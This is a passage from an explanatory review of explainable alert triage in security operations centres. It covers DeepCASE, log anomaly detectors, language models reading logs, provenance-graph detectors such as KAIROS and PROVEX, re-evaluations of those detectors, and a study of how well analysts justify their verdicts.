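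The groups can give an analyst useful context. In the researchers' data, programs identified themselves to websites by unusual names about 4,600 times, and DeepCASE divided these events into 19 groups. In one harmless group, 43% of the weight fell on another sign of unfamiliar software and 48% on empty places, because few other events had occurred that day. In a malicious group, 44% fell on the detection of an unknown cryptocurrency-mining program.

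### Workload and missed risks

The main data came from Lastline, a security company that employed three of the researchers during the work. They cover 10.5 million events over five months on 388,000 devices at 20 organisations. Van Ede and colleagues used the first month to build the groups and the other four to test them. No analysts took part in the test; the researchers simulated their judgements with risk levels that Lastline's triage system and operators had already assigned, from "info" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "attack".

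| Outcome in the last four months | Share of events |
|---|---|
| Matched a known group and received its risk level automatically | 86.72% |
| Formed a new group for an analyst to sample | 4.55% |
| Fitted no group, so an analyst had to read them one by one | 8.73% |

Overall, analysts would have had 90.53% fewer events to inspect. The 8.73% is still roughly 600,000 events, or about 5,000 a day across the 20 organisations.

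DeepCASE rated the risk of 47 events too low according to the paper's table, or 50 according to its text. Van Ede and colleagues report this as less than 0.001% of cases, but most of the 6.1 million automatically rated events were "info", the lowest level, so their risk could not be underestimated. Of the roughly 35,000 events whose true level was medium or above, DeepCASE underestimated 44, or 0.13%, which is still very low. In one of the worst errors, it rated the first sign of a backdoor called Bladabindi as "info" because no other events had come before it.

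It overestimated risk far more often. Only about 2% of the 150,615 events it rated "high" were high-risk or attacks. The 90.53% reduction counts every automatic rating as work saved. If analysts checked each event rated "high" or "attack", the reduction would drop to about 88%.

Two features of the data limit how far these results apply elsewhere. If both the triage system and the operators had missed an attack, the test would have counted it as harmless. One organisation supplied about two thirds of the events and 82% of those labelled as attacks, so the results mostly describe a single network.

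Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues (*On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance*, 2025) independently tested DeepCASE on 24.5 million Suricata alerts collected over five weeks at an educational institution. No real incidents occurred in that period, so they replayed ten successful attacks, which raised 616 alerts. They also copied some of the attack alerts into the training data, which should have helped DeepCASE. It still sent 99.2% of the attack alerts to manual review, correctly labelled about two, and dismissed about three as harmless.

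The manual pile still had a much higher share of attacks than the original queue. DeepCASE sent only 0.5% of non-attack alerts to review, so about one alert in 170 in the pile belonged to an attack, compared with fewer than one in 30,000 before. By the odds rule from the rare-event example, DeepCASE's failure to place an alert was strong evidence of an attack. But analysts would have had to investigate more than 100,000 of these alerts without an explanation.

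Switching off noisy detection rules helped more. The strictest version removed 99.6% of the irrelevant alerts before they reached DeepCASE. DeepCASE then labelled 71.7% of the attack alerts correctly, sent the rest to review and dismissed none.

### Attention weights as reasons

The attention weights in DeepCASE come from predicting which event follows, and an analyst assigns the risk level. At most, the weights explain why a sequence resembles others in its group. They don't show which event makes the sequence dangerous, though analysts could easily read a large weight that way.

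In another example from van Ede and colleagues, a machine logged in to a cryptocurrency mining pool four times, a tool detected a Bitcoin miner, and the machine showed "beaconing activity" three times. Beaconing is regular contact with an outside server, which malware uses to get instructions and ordinary programs use to check for updates. The three beaconing events received 97% of the weight, and the logins and the miner detection together received about 2%. An analyst would surely want to know about the miner, even if the low weights are right for prediction.

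Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation*, a 2019 paper on language processing, that attention weights may not show which inputs mattered. A common reason for doubt is that many networks mix the inputs before weighting them, so a weight no longer belongs to a single input. Van Ede and colleagues answer that DeepCASE multiplies each weight directly by its own event. This is an advantage, but the adjustment in step 3 weakens it, because that step looks for weights that would have led to the right prediction, and other weights might have done so too. The adjustment raised the share of sequences that passed the 0.2 threshold from 86% to 92%, so about 6% of all sequences have an explanation only because the system adjusted the weights after the fact.

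He, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk*, tested four other log anomaly detectors that use attention, on failure logs from the Thunderbird supercomputer. On average, removing the event with the largest attention weight weakened the verdict in only 61% of cases. For one detector, NeuralLog, the figure was 40%. (One sentence in the paper reverses the direction of this measure, but the paper's formula for training a new detector supports the reading used here.) The event with the largest weight was the root cause of the failure in 13.7% of cases, and the root cause was among the five events with the largest weights in 41%.

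The researchers then built FaithLog, a detector trained to weight the root cause heavily and to depend on the events it weights most. Removing the most heavily weighted event weakened the detector's prediction in 83% of cases on the Thunderbird dataset. That event was the root cause in only 34% of cases, so a detector can depend on the events it highlights even when they are not the root cause.

Teuwen and colleagues compared DeepCASE's weights with a SOC expert's ratings of how relevant each earlier event was to each attack alert. On the original data, about a quarter of DeepCASE's explanations were identical to the expert's, and about 30% were very different. DeepCASE did better without the SOC's noisy rules. But when a second expert rated a sample, the two experts agreed only about as much as DeepCASE agreed with the first. They had most trouble when none of the earlier events was relevant.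 This is also a problem for DeepCASE, because its weights must add up to 1, so it has to give weight to some events even when none is relevant.

### When software changes

A software update can change a log without changing what the computers do. If a new version of OpenStack printed "Network deallocated in 0.61 seconds", a parser would create a new template, and DeepLog would treat a routine step as a new event.

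Du and colleagues tested how new templates affect DeepLog, using a log from the Blue Gene/L supercomputer in which many templates appear only during certain periods. After training on the first 1% of the normal entries, DeepLog wrongly flagged 40.1% of the later normal ones. When a simulated user reported every false alarm and DeepLog learned from each report, the rate fell to 1.7%, which is still about 74,000 false alarms. DeepLog caught all the anomalies both times. The simulated user's reports were always correct, but if a real analyst reported an attack as a false alarm, DeepLog would learn to accept it.

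DeepCASE sends new event types to an analyst, which is safer but means more work after each change. In the Lastline data, it could handle 87.4% of events without updates and 94.2% with daily updates. Van Ede and colleagues found that the improvement came from new groups that analysts would have to label. Updating sometimes made the network less confident, because the same earlier events could now lead to more than one outcome.

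### How one wrong judgement spreads

When an analyst wrongly labels a group in DeepCASE, the mistake applies to every sequence in the group and every later match, rather than to a single alert. The largest group in the first month contained about 584,000 sequences.

Ten samples are enough if all the sequences in a group carry the same risk. But 238 of the 1,642 groups had mixed risk levels, and these held about a third of all grouped sequences. Most of the mixtures were of neighbouring levels, such as "low" and "medium". For a group of N sequences, h of which have the highest risk, the chance of finding at least one of those h in a sample of k is:

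P = 1 − C(N − h, k) / C(N, k)

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k sequences from N. If a group has 10,000 sequences and 10 of them are attacks, a random sample of ten has about a 1% chance of including an attack. The analyst would need to read about 670 sequences for an even chance of finding one.

Van Ede and colleagues calculate that ten samples per group give the right level for 97.8% of groups on average, but for only 84.5% of mixed groups. Reaching 95% for mixed groups would take 95 samples per group, and reaching 99% would take 262. Because the test used Lastline's existing labels, these figures don't account for analysts mistaking an attack for something harmless.

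A label can also be right at first and wrong later. Suppose a company hires testers to scan its network, and an analyst marks the resulting group of events as harmless. A year later, an intruder's scan produces the same events, and DeepCASE closes them automatically because it compares types of event and has no record of the contract. A label that is right for one machine can also be wrong for another. Van Ede and colleagues traced most of the less serious underestimates to sequences that analysts had first seen on unimportant machines and that later occurred on others.

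Attackers could exploit the groups by triggering extra events so that an attack resembles a harmless sequence. Adding random events mostly failed, because DeepCASE classed the result as unfamiliar and sent it to an analyst. An attacker who knew the groups could do better, but the researchers estimate that this is possible for only 6.3% of the groups.

A reused verdict is therefore safer if the analyst can see who made it, when, on which machines and from which samples, none of which the attention weights show.

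### Language models as log readers

Language models can read log entries as text and explain a verdict in plain words. Cost was an early obstacle. An estimate cited in *CodeAD* (2025) suggests that having GPT-4 read 200 million short log lines, an hour's output from a large system, could cost $60,000. Prices have changed, but many systems still use a language model for only part of the work. In CodeAD, for instance, the model writes detection rules as program code that is cheap to run and that people can read.

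Models have also tended to flag too many normal events as anomalous. In *Log Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models via Knowledge-Enriched Fusion* (2025), smaller models labelled nearly every event as anomalous. Mistral-7B, one of the larger models tested but small by current standards, was more precise but still mislabelled many normal entries. Giving the models relevant log entries for comparison improved results substantially, but giving them a summary of the whole log helped only slightly. Both the models and the analysts in the interview studies needed information about what was normal on the system.

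*LogSemFuse* (Jabri, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with existing detectors such as DeepLog. It also looks for short runs of events that are more common in abnormal sessions, and for matches to rules that a language model wrote from groups of past anomalies. It combines these signals into a verdict, then shows the analyst the matched runs and rules with a written comparison of expected and actual behaviour. On HDFS and two supercomputer logs, it found 98.8% of the anomalies that the original detectors missed.

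An analyst can check a matched run, such as an error in receiving data followed by two "Received block" entries, by finding it in the log. The written comparison is harder to check. Fourteen people rated LogSemFuse's explanations at 4.13 out of 5 on average, and those of a language model alone at 3.06, but these ratings measure how good an explanation seems. As with the malware tools, the detector and the language model may also have relied on different evidence.

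*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian et al., 2026) describes a more realistic test, which used records of what programs did on Windows and Linux computers. In each of 51 scenarios, five leading language models had to judge whether an alert was real, or find out how an attacker had kept access, moved to another machine or stolen data. The researchers staged 25 of the scenarios and took the other 26 from a large public dataset. Fifteen of the 51 were harmless.

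Several models were good at recognising stolen data. On the other tasks, the models often reported harmless activity as an attack, and larger models did not always do better than smaller ones. Some models improved on every task when the researchers condensed the logs into one line for each action a program took on a file or connection. In one scenario, this reduced 1.2 million lines to about 5,200. The researchers gave the models the relevant part of the log, but an AI agent investigating alerts would have to find it.

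Anand and colleagues compared the explanations with detailed records of each attack. When a model had correctly identified an attack, its explanation usually covered the main actions and added few false details. False alarms had no attack to compare with, so the researchers read those explanations to see what had misled the models. Unusual file or program names and large amounts of activity often seemed to be the cause. An analyst could confirm every name and number in such an explanation against the log and still miss the mistake, unless they knew that the activity was normal for that machine.

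## Showing an attack as a graph of linked actions

A log shows the order of events, but not which event led to another. Hundreds of programs write to a busy computer's log at once, so two consecutive steps of an attack may be thousands of lines apart. A provenance graph connects these steps by recording which program acted on what.

### From audit log to graph

Windows and Linux can both log the requests that programs make to the operating system, such as opening a file, starting another program or sending data over a network. Each entry identifies the process (a running program) that made the request, the operation and its object. Software turns each process, file and network connection into a node, and each operation into a timestamped arrow, called an edge. The names in the entries identify the nodes, whereas log parsing for a detector like DeepLog separates names from message templates.

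Jiang, Bilot and colleagues (2025), in *Orthrus*, give an example of ordinary activity. The web server nginx receives a request from an address, opens and reads index.html, sends data back to the same address and closes the file. In the example that Dhanuka and Rastogi (2025) use in *PROVEX*, an attacker has taken control of the same kind of server:

| Subject | Operation | Object |
|---|---|---|
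| nginx, the web server | executes | bash, a command shell |
| bash | reads | /etc/passwd, the list of user accounts |
| bash | sends data to | an outside address |

The graph shows that the web server started the shell that read /etc/passwd and contacted the outside address. A server that only delivers pages has little reason to start a shell, so someone may be using it to run commands. No single row is proof of an attack, because administrators use bash all day and many harmless programs read /etc/passwd to look up user names. An analyst can follow the edges backwards to look for how an attacker got in, and forwards to see what else the shell did.

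### How KAIROS scores an edge

PROVEX explains the alerts of KAIROS, an anomaly detector that Cheng, Lv and colleagues (2023) describe in *Kairos*. KAIROS uses a graph neural network, which takes account of a node's neighbours as well as the node itself. Its developers train it on harmless activity only. It processes each new edge in four steps:

1. Look up the state of the two nodes, which is a list of 100 numbers summarising each node's history, and combine it with the states of some of their neighbours.
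2. Use the result to estimate a probability for each of nine operations, such as read, write and execute.
3. Compare the estimate with what happened. The reconstruction error is −ln P, where P is the probability given to the actual operation.
4. Update the states of both nodes.

The error is about 0.1 if KAIROS gave the actual operation a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. A high error means the operation was unexpected for those two nodes at that point in their history. Both attacks and software updates can produce such operations.

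KAIROS therefore looks for unusual events that are connected to each other. It divides time into windows of 15 minutes and calls a node suspicious if it meets two conditions. One of its edges must have an error more than 1.5 standard deviations above the window's average, and the node must be rare in normal activity. The measure of rarity is:

IDF(v) = ln( N / (Nᵥ + 1) )

N is the number of windows and Nᵥ is the number that contain node v. Windows that share a suspicious node join the same queue. Each window's score is the average of its high errors, and the queue's score is the product of its windows' scores. Three linked windows with scores of 4, 5 and 6 give a queue score of 120, while an isolated window with a score of 9 gives 9. This helps detect attackers who work slowly over hours or days, but a harmless new program that runs all afternoon can build up a high score in the same way.

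KAIROS raises an alert when a queue's score exceeds a limit. It summarizes the candidate attack as a small graph by merging repeated edges, keeping those with high errors, and using the Louvain method to find groups of closely connected nodes.

Cheng and colleagues tested KAIROS on seven datasets from DARPA, the US defence research agency, which had hired teams to attack monitored computers. KAIROS flagged every window that contained attack activity. In one dataset, it reduced the flagged windows from 3.4 million edges to a summary with 31. It also raised false alarms, some about screencap, a program absent from the training data.

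One summary graph left out the connections between a hijacked Firefox browser and two of the attacker's addresses, because Firefox contacts outside addresses all the time. An analyst could still have understood the attack from the graph, but would not have known to block those two addresses.

### How PROVEX looks for the edges that mattered

A summary graph shows which events KAIROS selected, but not why their errors were high. Dhanuka and Rastogi built PROVEX to add that explanation after an alert. It selects the 25 events with the highest errors in each flagged window and up to 20 nodes with the highest total error.

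PROVEX then applies three explanation methods. Each learns a mask, which gives every nearby edge a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much the detector can use that edge. The methods differ in what they optimise:

- GraphMask looks for a small set of edges that reproduces the detector's result. PROVEX's version minimises the difference between the error on the masked graph and the error on the full graph, with a penalty for keeping many edges.
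- GNNExplainer maximises the mutual information between the masked graph and the prediction, so it looks for the edges that carry the most information about that prediction. PROVEX runs it on one event at a time, with the actual operation as the target.
- VA-TGExplainer, which Dhanuka and Rastogi developed from earlier methods, learns a mean and a spread for each edge's mask instead of a single number. They had found that standard methods could pick different edges after a slight change in the starting values, especially when several explanations were equally plausible.

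VA-TGExplainer minimises:

E[ CE(f(G ⊙ m), y) ] + λ₁ KL( N(μ, σ²) ‖ N(0, 1) ) + λ₂ Ω(φ(μ))

The first term is the detector's average error for the actual operation y when the mask m is applied to the graph G. The second keeps the distribution of masks, with mean μ and variance σ², close to a standard normal distribution. The third favours explanations with few edges, where φ converts μ into a number between 0 and 1. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two terms.

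The first term seems to work against the method's purpose, because KAIROS raises an alert when errors are high, but this term favours masks that lower the error. As written, the formula favours edges that make the event look more normal rather than those that made it suspicious. GNNExplainer probably has the same problem, since its target is also the actual operation. GraphMask avoids it because it is designed to preserve the original error.

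### One attack and five removed edges

Dhanuka and Rastogi tested PROVEX on one attack, which took place on 6 April 2018 on a DARPA test computer known as CADETS. Of 118,635 events, 10,833 had errors above the threshold of 5.016, which means that KAIROS had given the actual operation a probability below 0.7%. The researchers then removed edges one at a time and ran KAIROS again:

| Action recorded by the removed edge | Alert without it | Fall in anomaly score | GraphMask score |
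|---|---|---|---|
| The web server starts the shell | Stopped | 78% | 0.85 |
| The shell acts on the file /tmp/lib.so | Stopped | 52% | 0.79 |
| The shell contacts an outside address | Stopped | 41% | 0.72 |
| The remote-login service acts on a log | Still raised | 3% | 0.12 |
| The task scheduler acts on temporary data | Still raised | 1% | 0.08 |

This is the best evidence in the paper that PROVEX finds edges KAIROS relied on, but it covers only five edges and includes no comparison with edges picked at random. The second edge involves a file in a temporary folder, and none of the five involves the password file from the opening example. Removing any one of the first three edges stopped the alert, so KAIROS might have missed this attack if one of those actions had not been logged.

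The paper reports two fidelity measures for GNNExplainer, a comprehensiveness of 0.82 and a sufficiency of 0.15. The survey *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (2025) distinguishes between counterfactual explanations of graph networks, which contain the edges necessary for a decision, and factual explanations, which contain edges that are enough to produce it. Comprehensiveness tests for a counterfactual explanation by removing the chosen edges, and sufficiency tests for a factual one by keeping only those edges.

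The two figures are hard to interpret because the paper defines each measure in two ways. High sufficiency is good in one passage and bad in another, so 0.15 could be strong or weak, although low values count as good in the results table. One definition of comprehensiveness is a drop in probability, but a probability below 0.7% cannot drop by 0.82. The 0.82 figure makes more sense under the other definition, as an 82% drop in the anomaly score.

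There are no fidelity figures for VA-TGExplainer. PROVEX also omits the spread of each edge's mask from its final report, so an analyst would not see the uncertainty the method was meant to capture.

GraphMask takes one to two seconds per event, GNNExplainer two to three, and VA-TGExplainer three to five. The alert covered five windows, so running GraphMask on 25 events in each, one at a time, would take two to four minutes. Dhanuka and Rastogi describe PROVEX as a tool to run after an alert or on request, which suits investigation better than triage.

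Dhanuka and Rastogi themselves judged how useful the explanations were, with informal feedback from peers, in a qualitative case study of this attack. They did not test PROVEX with working analysts, so nobody knows whether it would make analysts' verdicts faster or more accurate. Dhanuka, Rastogi and their peers also had an advantage over an analyst at triage, because they already knew from DARPA's records that the attack was real.

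One of the false alarms is closer to an analyst's usual problem. After the attack, KAIROS flagged rare but harmless maintenance, and PROVEX highlighted the unusual edges. The explanation was faithful to the detector, but an analyst would have needed a maintenance schedule to dismiss the alert.

Dhanuka and Rastogi would eventually like to show analysts notes such as "Rare event (never observed before)" beside the edge from nginx to bash. None of the three masks measures whether an event is rare, but a search of past logs could. An analyst could also check the result of that search, which isn't possible with a GraphMask score of 0.85.

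### Do graphs explain themselves?

*Provenance-based Intrusion Detection* (2018) points out that investigators used provenance to explain intrusions long before neural networks could search it. For a 2023 study, *Are we there yet?*, Dong, Li and colleagues interviewed ten technical managers, five at companies that make EDR products and five at organisations that use them. All ten considered provenance-based EDR more effective than conventional EDR, mainly because its results were easier to interpret. Two said that a newcomer could understand most provenance graphs after 7 to 14 days of training.

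These were managers' opinions, not tests of analysts, and they applied only to concise graphs. In a follow-up questionnaire with 37 valid responses, the most popular answers were fewer than 50 nodes per alarm and fewer than 0.1 alarms per computer per day. Dong and colleagues then ran three detectors on data from more than 300 computers belonging to a security company's customers:

| Detector | Nodes per alarm | Alarms per computer per day |
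|---|---|---|
| Industry target | under 50 | under 0.1 |
| ProvDetector | 5 | 56.3 |
| HOLMES | 81 | 12.1 |
| UNICORN | 17,853 | 0.13 |

For 300 computers, ProvDetector would produce almost 17,000 tiny graphs a day, and UNICORN would produce about 39 graphs with nearly 18,000 nodes each. Analysts could not realistically review either output. KAIROS was not in this test, but its summary graphs had 20 nodes or fewer in six of the seven DARPA datasets.

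Even a small graph can link events that did not influence each other. A browser that has been open for a week has read thousands of files and web pages, and the graph links all of them to anything the browser writes afterwards, though most had no influence on it. Researchers call this dependence explosion. EDR data can make it worse. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) uses an EDR dataset that records when a program starts to access data but not each read and write. The paper's graph of this data includes every connection that might have existed, so some of its edges may represent connections that never did.

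Other edges are missing because nobody logged the activity. Full logging can slow a system down heavily. Dong and colleagues found that Auditd, a common Linux logging tool, added up to 821% to the time nginx took to handle a request on a single-processor machine, while the questionnaire's target was an overhead below 3%. A team that logs less to reduce this delay also loses edges, and an analyst can't tell from the graph whether a missing action never happened or was never logged.

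Someone also has to interpret the edges. The edge from bash to an outside address could represent theft, a download or a routine update. *OCR-APT* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to turn unusual parts of a graph into a written account of an attack. Karbab checked malware descriptions and found the most errors in claims about behaviour, and a written account of a graph consists largely of such claims. Analysts would need to see which edges support each sentence.

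### Are these detectors practical?

Recent re-evaluations are much less favourable than the original papers. Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt eight leading detectors in a single framework and identified nine shortcomings. They concluded in *Sometimes Simpler is Better* that the systems were not viable for practical deployment, although they had been reported to perform almost perfectly.

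Some of those reports depend on generous scoring. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, examined the code of nine detectors. One of them, ThreaTrace, raised 994 alarms on CADETS, of which only 7 were about nodes that its own answer key labelled as part of the attack. Its reported precision was 0.938, which would normally mean that about 94% of its alarms were correct, because the scoring method also gave credit for detections within two steps of a labelled node. An analyst following up those alarms could have spent most of the day on nodes that were only near the attack.

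Moon and colleagues also found that the released KAIROS code contains a fixed alert limit for each day, with no record of where the limits came from. Cheng and colleagues say they set the limit using harmless data. Outsiders cannot confirm from the code how KAIROS would choose a limit on a new network, though Moon and colleagues do not accuse Cheng and colleagues of using the test answers.

Guerra and colleagues compared four learned detectors with a simple allowlist, which flags any program whose name or path did not appear in the training data. They scored each on F1, which combines the share of flagged processes that are malicious with the share of malicious processes that the detector finds. The allowlist had the highest F1 on all four DARPA datasets at the thresholds they had set in advance. When they later lowered the threshold of their own neural detector, Theseus, it clearly outperformed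 the allowlist on the dataset with the most detailed records.

The allowlist's explanation is one sentence, "this program has not run here before", and an analyst can check it in seconds. But the allowlist cannot detect misuse of familiar programs. If administrators had used bash on the web server during training, the allowlist would not have flagged the shell in the PROVEX example.

The same study shows that an accurate alert may still give an investigator little help. On CADETS, 88% of the processes flagged by a detector called Velox were malicious, but its F1 was only 0.007 out of 1, so it found well under 1% of the attack's processes. One correct alert can be enough to start an investigation, but the analyst would have to find nearly everything else. Only 24% of the CADETS fields that should describe programs, files and connections are filled in, so the dataset is a poor basis for judging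 how much PROVEX could show on a well-logged network.

*How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors, including KAIROS, on data from customers of a large technology company. The data included two real attacks. One began much like the NCSA break-in, through a weak password on a PostgreSQL database, and the attackers used more than 2,000 cloud computers to mine cryptocurrency. In the other, the intruder was already stealing information when logging began, so no graph could show how they got in.

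Xiao and colleagues measured the chance that a detector scores a malicious node above a harmless one, for which guessing would give 50%. KAIROS achieved 56% on the mining attack and 48% on the theft, but they tested only part of it, scoring individual nodes and leaving out the step that joins windows into queues. NodLink, which analyses the text of commands, achieved 92% and 94%. On average, the detectors did worse when the researchers trained them on one computer and used them on another.

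NodLink flagged about 67,000 nodes in the mining attack, since every run of the same program creates a new process and therefore a new node. That is more than an analyst could realistically work through, but grouping the nodes by program for display leaves a manageable 433 items, of which 112 were malicious.

The most useful evidence in that attack was the text of the commands, which the attackers had disguised with Base64 encoding. Xiao and colleagues showed that a language model could decode one command and identify the mining script it downloaded. KAIROS records a program's path but not the command that started it, so PROVEX could at best point an analyst to the right process. The analyst would then have to find the command in the original log.

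## Twelve analysts asked to justify their verdicts

Analysts who close an alert or pass it on also have to explain why, both to colleagues on the next shift and to any customer who asks why the SOC ignored an attack. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested whether analysts can do this. They compared analysts' reasons with the known cause of each alarm, whereas interviews like those by Alahmadi and colleagues record what analysts say about their work. They searched 257 documents for earlier tests of this kind and found only one, which had four participants.

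### Six alarms in thirty minutes

In April 2025, twelve full-time analysts at one SOC in the German-speaking countries judged six cases, all from alarms that the SOC's standard rules had raised a few weeks earlier. The analysts had their usual access to the SIEM with its raw logs, the platform where they document cases, and an asset database that lists each machine's role, owner and part of the network. They could not talk to each other or use AI, which the SOC did not use anyway. They had 30 minutes, about five per case, to decide whether each alarm was true or false and write down the reason as specifically as possible.

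| What had happened | Alarm | Deciding fact | Logged events | Right verdicts (of 12) | Valid explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scheduled scan looked for security weaknesses | False | The asset database lists the source as the organisation's own scanner | 2,034 | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' machines made outside connections | False | A firewall rule allows this traffic for developers | 1,340 | 11 | 1 |
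| A machine tried to contact an attacker's control server | True | A trap for look-ups of malicious addresses caught the attempt | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| A Windows connectivity check produced a flood of web traffic | False (disputed) | The traffic went to Microsoft's test address | 31,518 | 9 | 2 |
| A device on unstable Wi-Fi sent the same data again | False | The source address belongs to the Wi-Fi network | 2 | 9 | 3 |
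| Security software quarantined a malicious PowerShell script | True | The alert gives a virus label, the file and an outside user's account | 2 | 10 | 4 |

Three reviewers assessed the analysts' explanations. They generally accepted an explanation if it showed that the analyst understood why the alarm was true or false, or if it would help another analyst. They did not accept "Everything is normal" as a reason for calling an alarm false, because it only repeats the verdict. They never accepted an explanation of a wrong verdict. The reviewers agreed on 82% of their assessments and settled the rest by discussion.

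### Right verdicts without valid reasons

The analysts gave the right verdict in 60 of 72 cases, or 83%. Only 22 of those 60 verdicts came with a valid explanation, which is 37% of the right verdicts and 31% of all 72. In three cases the analyst gave the right verdict but no explanation, so 39% of the 57 explanations for right verdicts were valid. (The results for the individual cases add up to 23 valid explanations, one more than the paper's total.)

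The 83% is also less impressive because four of the six alarms were false, so an analyst who called every alarm false would have scored 67%. On the two true alarms, analysts were right 19 times out of 24, dismissed the threat four times and gave no answer once.

The scan and the developer traffic show the gap between correct verdicts and correct reasons most clearly. All the analysts recognised the scan as a false alarm, and eight explained it correctly, since one entry in the asset database was enough to explain it. Eleven recognised the developer traffic as harmless, but only one gave a valid reason, "developer test". Another wrote "download Ubuntu", referring to the operating system. The SOC normally treats such downloads as true alarms because they can hide malicious activity, so this reason, though not strictly wrong, supported the opposite verdict.

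Some participants confirmed that they had called the developer traffic harmless because it felt normal. Such intuition can be accurate, and an analyst with a long queue needs it. But a colleague cannot check it, and an intruder's download may feel just as normal.

For the true alarms, several analysts repeated the tools' output. Some gave the name of the alert, "Suspected Botnet", as their reason. Others wrote that the security software had recognised the script as malicious, which would be true of any alert from that software, including a false one. One analyst gave a better answer, noting that the PowerShell script had come from Edge, a web browser. Another noticed a hacking tool's name and a strange user, and concluded that hired testers were at work. If so, the NCSA researchers would have called this alert a benign trigger, although here it counted as a true alarm.

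Four analysts got all six verdicts right, but none gave more than two valid explanations, and one gave only one. The analyst who gave the most valid explanations, four, got one verdict wrong. A manager who counted only right verdicts would rank that analyst below the four who made no errors.

### Information that was available but hard to find

In a questionnaire after the exercise, participants often blamed "missing information", but nearly everything they asked for, such as the role of a machine or the owner of an address, was in the logs or the asset database. Moosmann and colleagues conclude that the analysts had trouble finding, filtering and interpreting this information in the time they had.

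The connectivity check accounted for about 90% of the events in the exercise. Many analysts commented on how regular the traffic was and overlooked the important detail, its destination address. The Wi-Fi case had only two events, but analysts did little better because they had to combine clues from several fields. Cutting the amount of data would therefore solve only part of the problem.

The developer traffic is a partial exception. The paper lists the firewall rule among the facts of the case, but also describes the case as depending on business knowledge missing from the logs. An analyst may see that a rule allowed some traffic without knowing why the organisation created the rule.

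*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a field study of another SOC, found that existing tools supported single look-ups but did little to reduce the work of assembling evidence from several systems.

Analysts also skip easy checks. For *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert* (2025), Kersten, Beelen and colleagues recorded five junior analysts at a commercial SOC thinking aloud during 400 investigations. The analysts considered context, such as connection logs, in 97% of investigations. They considered the detection rule or the alert's relevance in only 53%, and earlier or related alerts in 48%. They often remembered that an alert was common, but the researchers found only one case of an analyst searching the SIEM to see how often it had occurred.

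### Who explained well, and how far the result reaches

According to Moosmann and colleagues, neither confidence nor experience predicted who would explain well. One participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasons, and one with a low opinion of their own ability gave several good ones. But more than 70% of the participants had at least ten years in IT, and none had worked as a SOC analyst for more than three years, so the study could hardly have detected a benefit from long SOC experience. Some of the questionnaire figures also do not fit twelve people. Average confidence ratings of 2.64 and 2.71 on a five-point scale are possible with 14 respondents but not with 12.

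The researchers attribute good performance to the analysts' method. The three top performers compared several log fields, checked the SIEM against the asset database and looked for related events. One of the weakest analysts finished in 18 minutes, expressed high confidence and did not look at the detailed fields. The attribution is plausible, but two of the three top performers gave only two valid explanations each, and four other analysts gave at least as many.

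The test may also underestimate what the analysts knew. Most said they had too little time, though two disagreed. Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that some may have known the reason but expressed it badly, since they had little practice writing explanations. In their normal work, 92% ask colleagues when unsure, which the exercise did not allow. The researchers also anonymised machine and user names, which may have removed clues analysts usually recognise.

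Whether an explanation counted as valid depended on the reviewers' judgement. One reviewer thought "developer test" was too vague, and another, who had inside knowledge of the SOC, accepted it. The final decision was to accept it; otherwise, no analyst would have been credited with explaining the developer traffic. But even if the reviewers were wrong to reject half of the 35 explanations they judged faulty, about a third of the correct verdicts would still have lacked a valid explanation.

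The correct verdict on the connectivity check is uncertain. The paper's summary of cases lists it as a false positive, but a footnote describes it as a true alarm because the machine should never have produced such traffic. The footnote may be referring to the source of the traffic, a load balancer, which distributes requests among servers. If the footnote is right, the nine analysts who called the alarm false were wrong and the other three were right, so the number of right verdicts would fall from 60 to 54, or 75%.

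Moosmann and colleagues show that a team can have a good record of verdicts without being able to justify most of them. They studied twelve people in one SOC, so they cannot show how common the problem is, and they do not claim that their results apply to other SOCs.

### Past verdicts as training data

This matters for machine learning because many tools, including DeepCASE and the classifier at TalTech, rely on labels that people gave to past alerts. A label records what the analyst decided but not why, so the model has to learn its own way of distinguishing the two kinds of alert.

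A classifier trained on the eleven correct "false alarm" verdicts about the developer traffic could learn that Ubuntu downloads are harmless on any machine, when they were harmless in this case because a firewall rule permits them for developers. It would then dismiss the same download on a machine in the accounts department. A language model trained on analysts' written reasons could fail differently, by learning to produce sentences like "everything is normal".

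The tool could ask analysts to attach the log entry or asset record that decided the case. Selecting a record takes less time than writing a paragraph, and a colleague could check the record. Engineers could then exclude verdicts without attached evidence from the training data. Moosmann and colleagues recommend that alerts include details of the machine, known business processes and recent network changes, starting with the kinds of alert that repeatedly cause uncertainty.

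Researchers have also begun to examine the verdicts AI agents reach and how they gather and use evidence. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes one such study, of 6,235 investigations by agents.

### A fixed procedure for investigating alerts

A SOC can also tell analysts what to look for. Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *‘Give Me Structure’*, worked with senior analysts at a commercial SOC in Eindhoven to develop a procedure with 13 steps in four stages:

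1. Relevance: how specific and how recent is the detection rule, and does the SOC's agreement with the customer cover this machine?
2. Other alerts: how often has this alert occurred before, and what other alerts occurred around the same time?
3. Context: what do the logs and the traffic show, what is the machine for, and has its behaviour changed?
4. Evidence of an attack: what would the attack do, who is behind it, did it succeed, and does it matter to this customer?

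The procedure does not tell analysts what to conclude. To test it, the researchers had ten newly recruited junior analysts investigate 80 alerts each. Five analysts used the procedure and five did not. The alerts came from a real network, except for 22 that the researchers produced by replaying recorded malware traffic. A senior analyst judged 50 of the 200 different alerts, and the researchers scored the junior analysts' verdicts against these judgements. This gave 100 scored verdicts per group.

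| Alerts | Right with the procedure | Right without it |
|---|---|---|
| Worth escalating | 39 of 44 (89%) | 29 of 44 (66%) |
| Not worth escalating | 53 of 56 (95%) | 53 of 56 (95%) |
| All | 92 of 100 | 82 of 100 |

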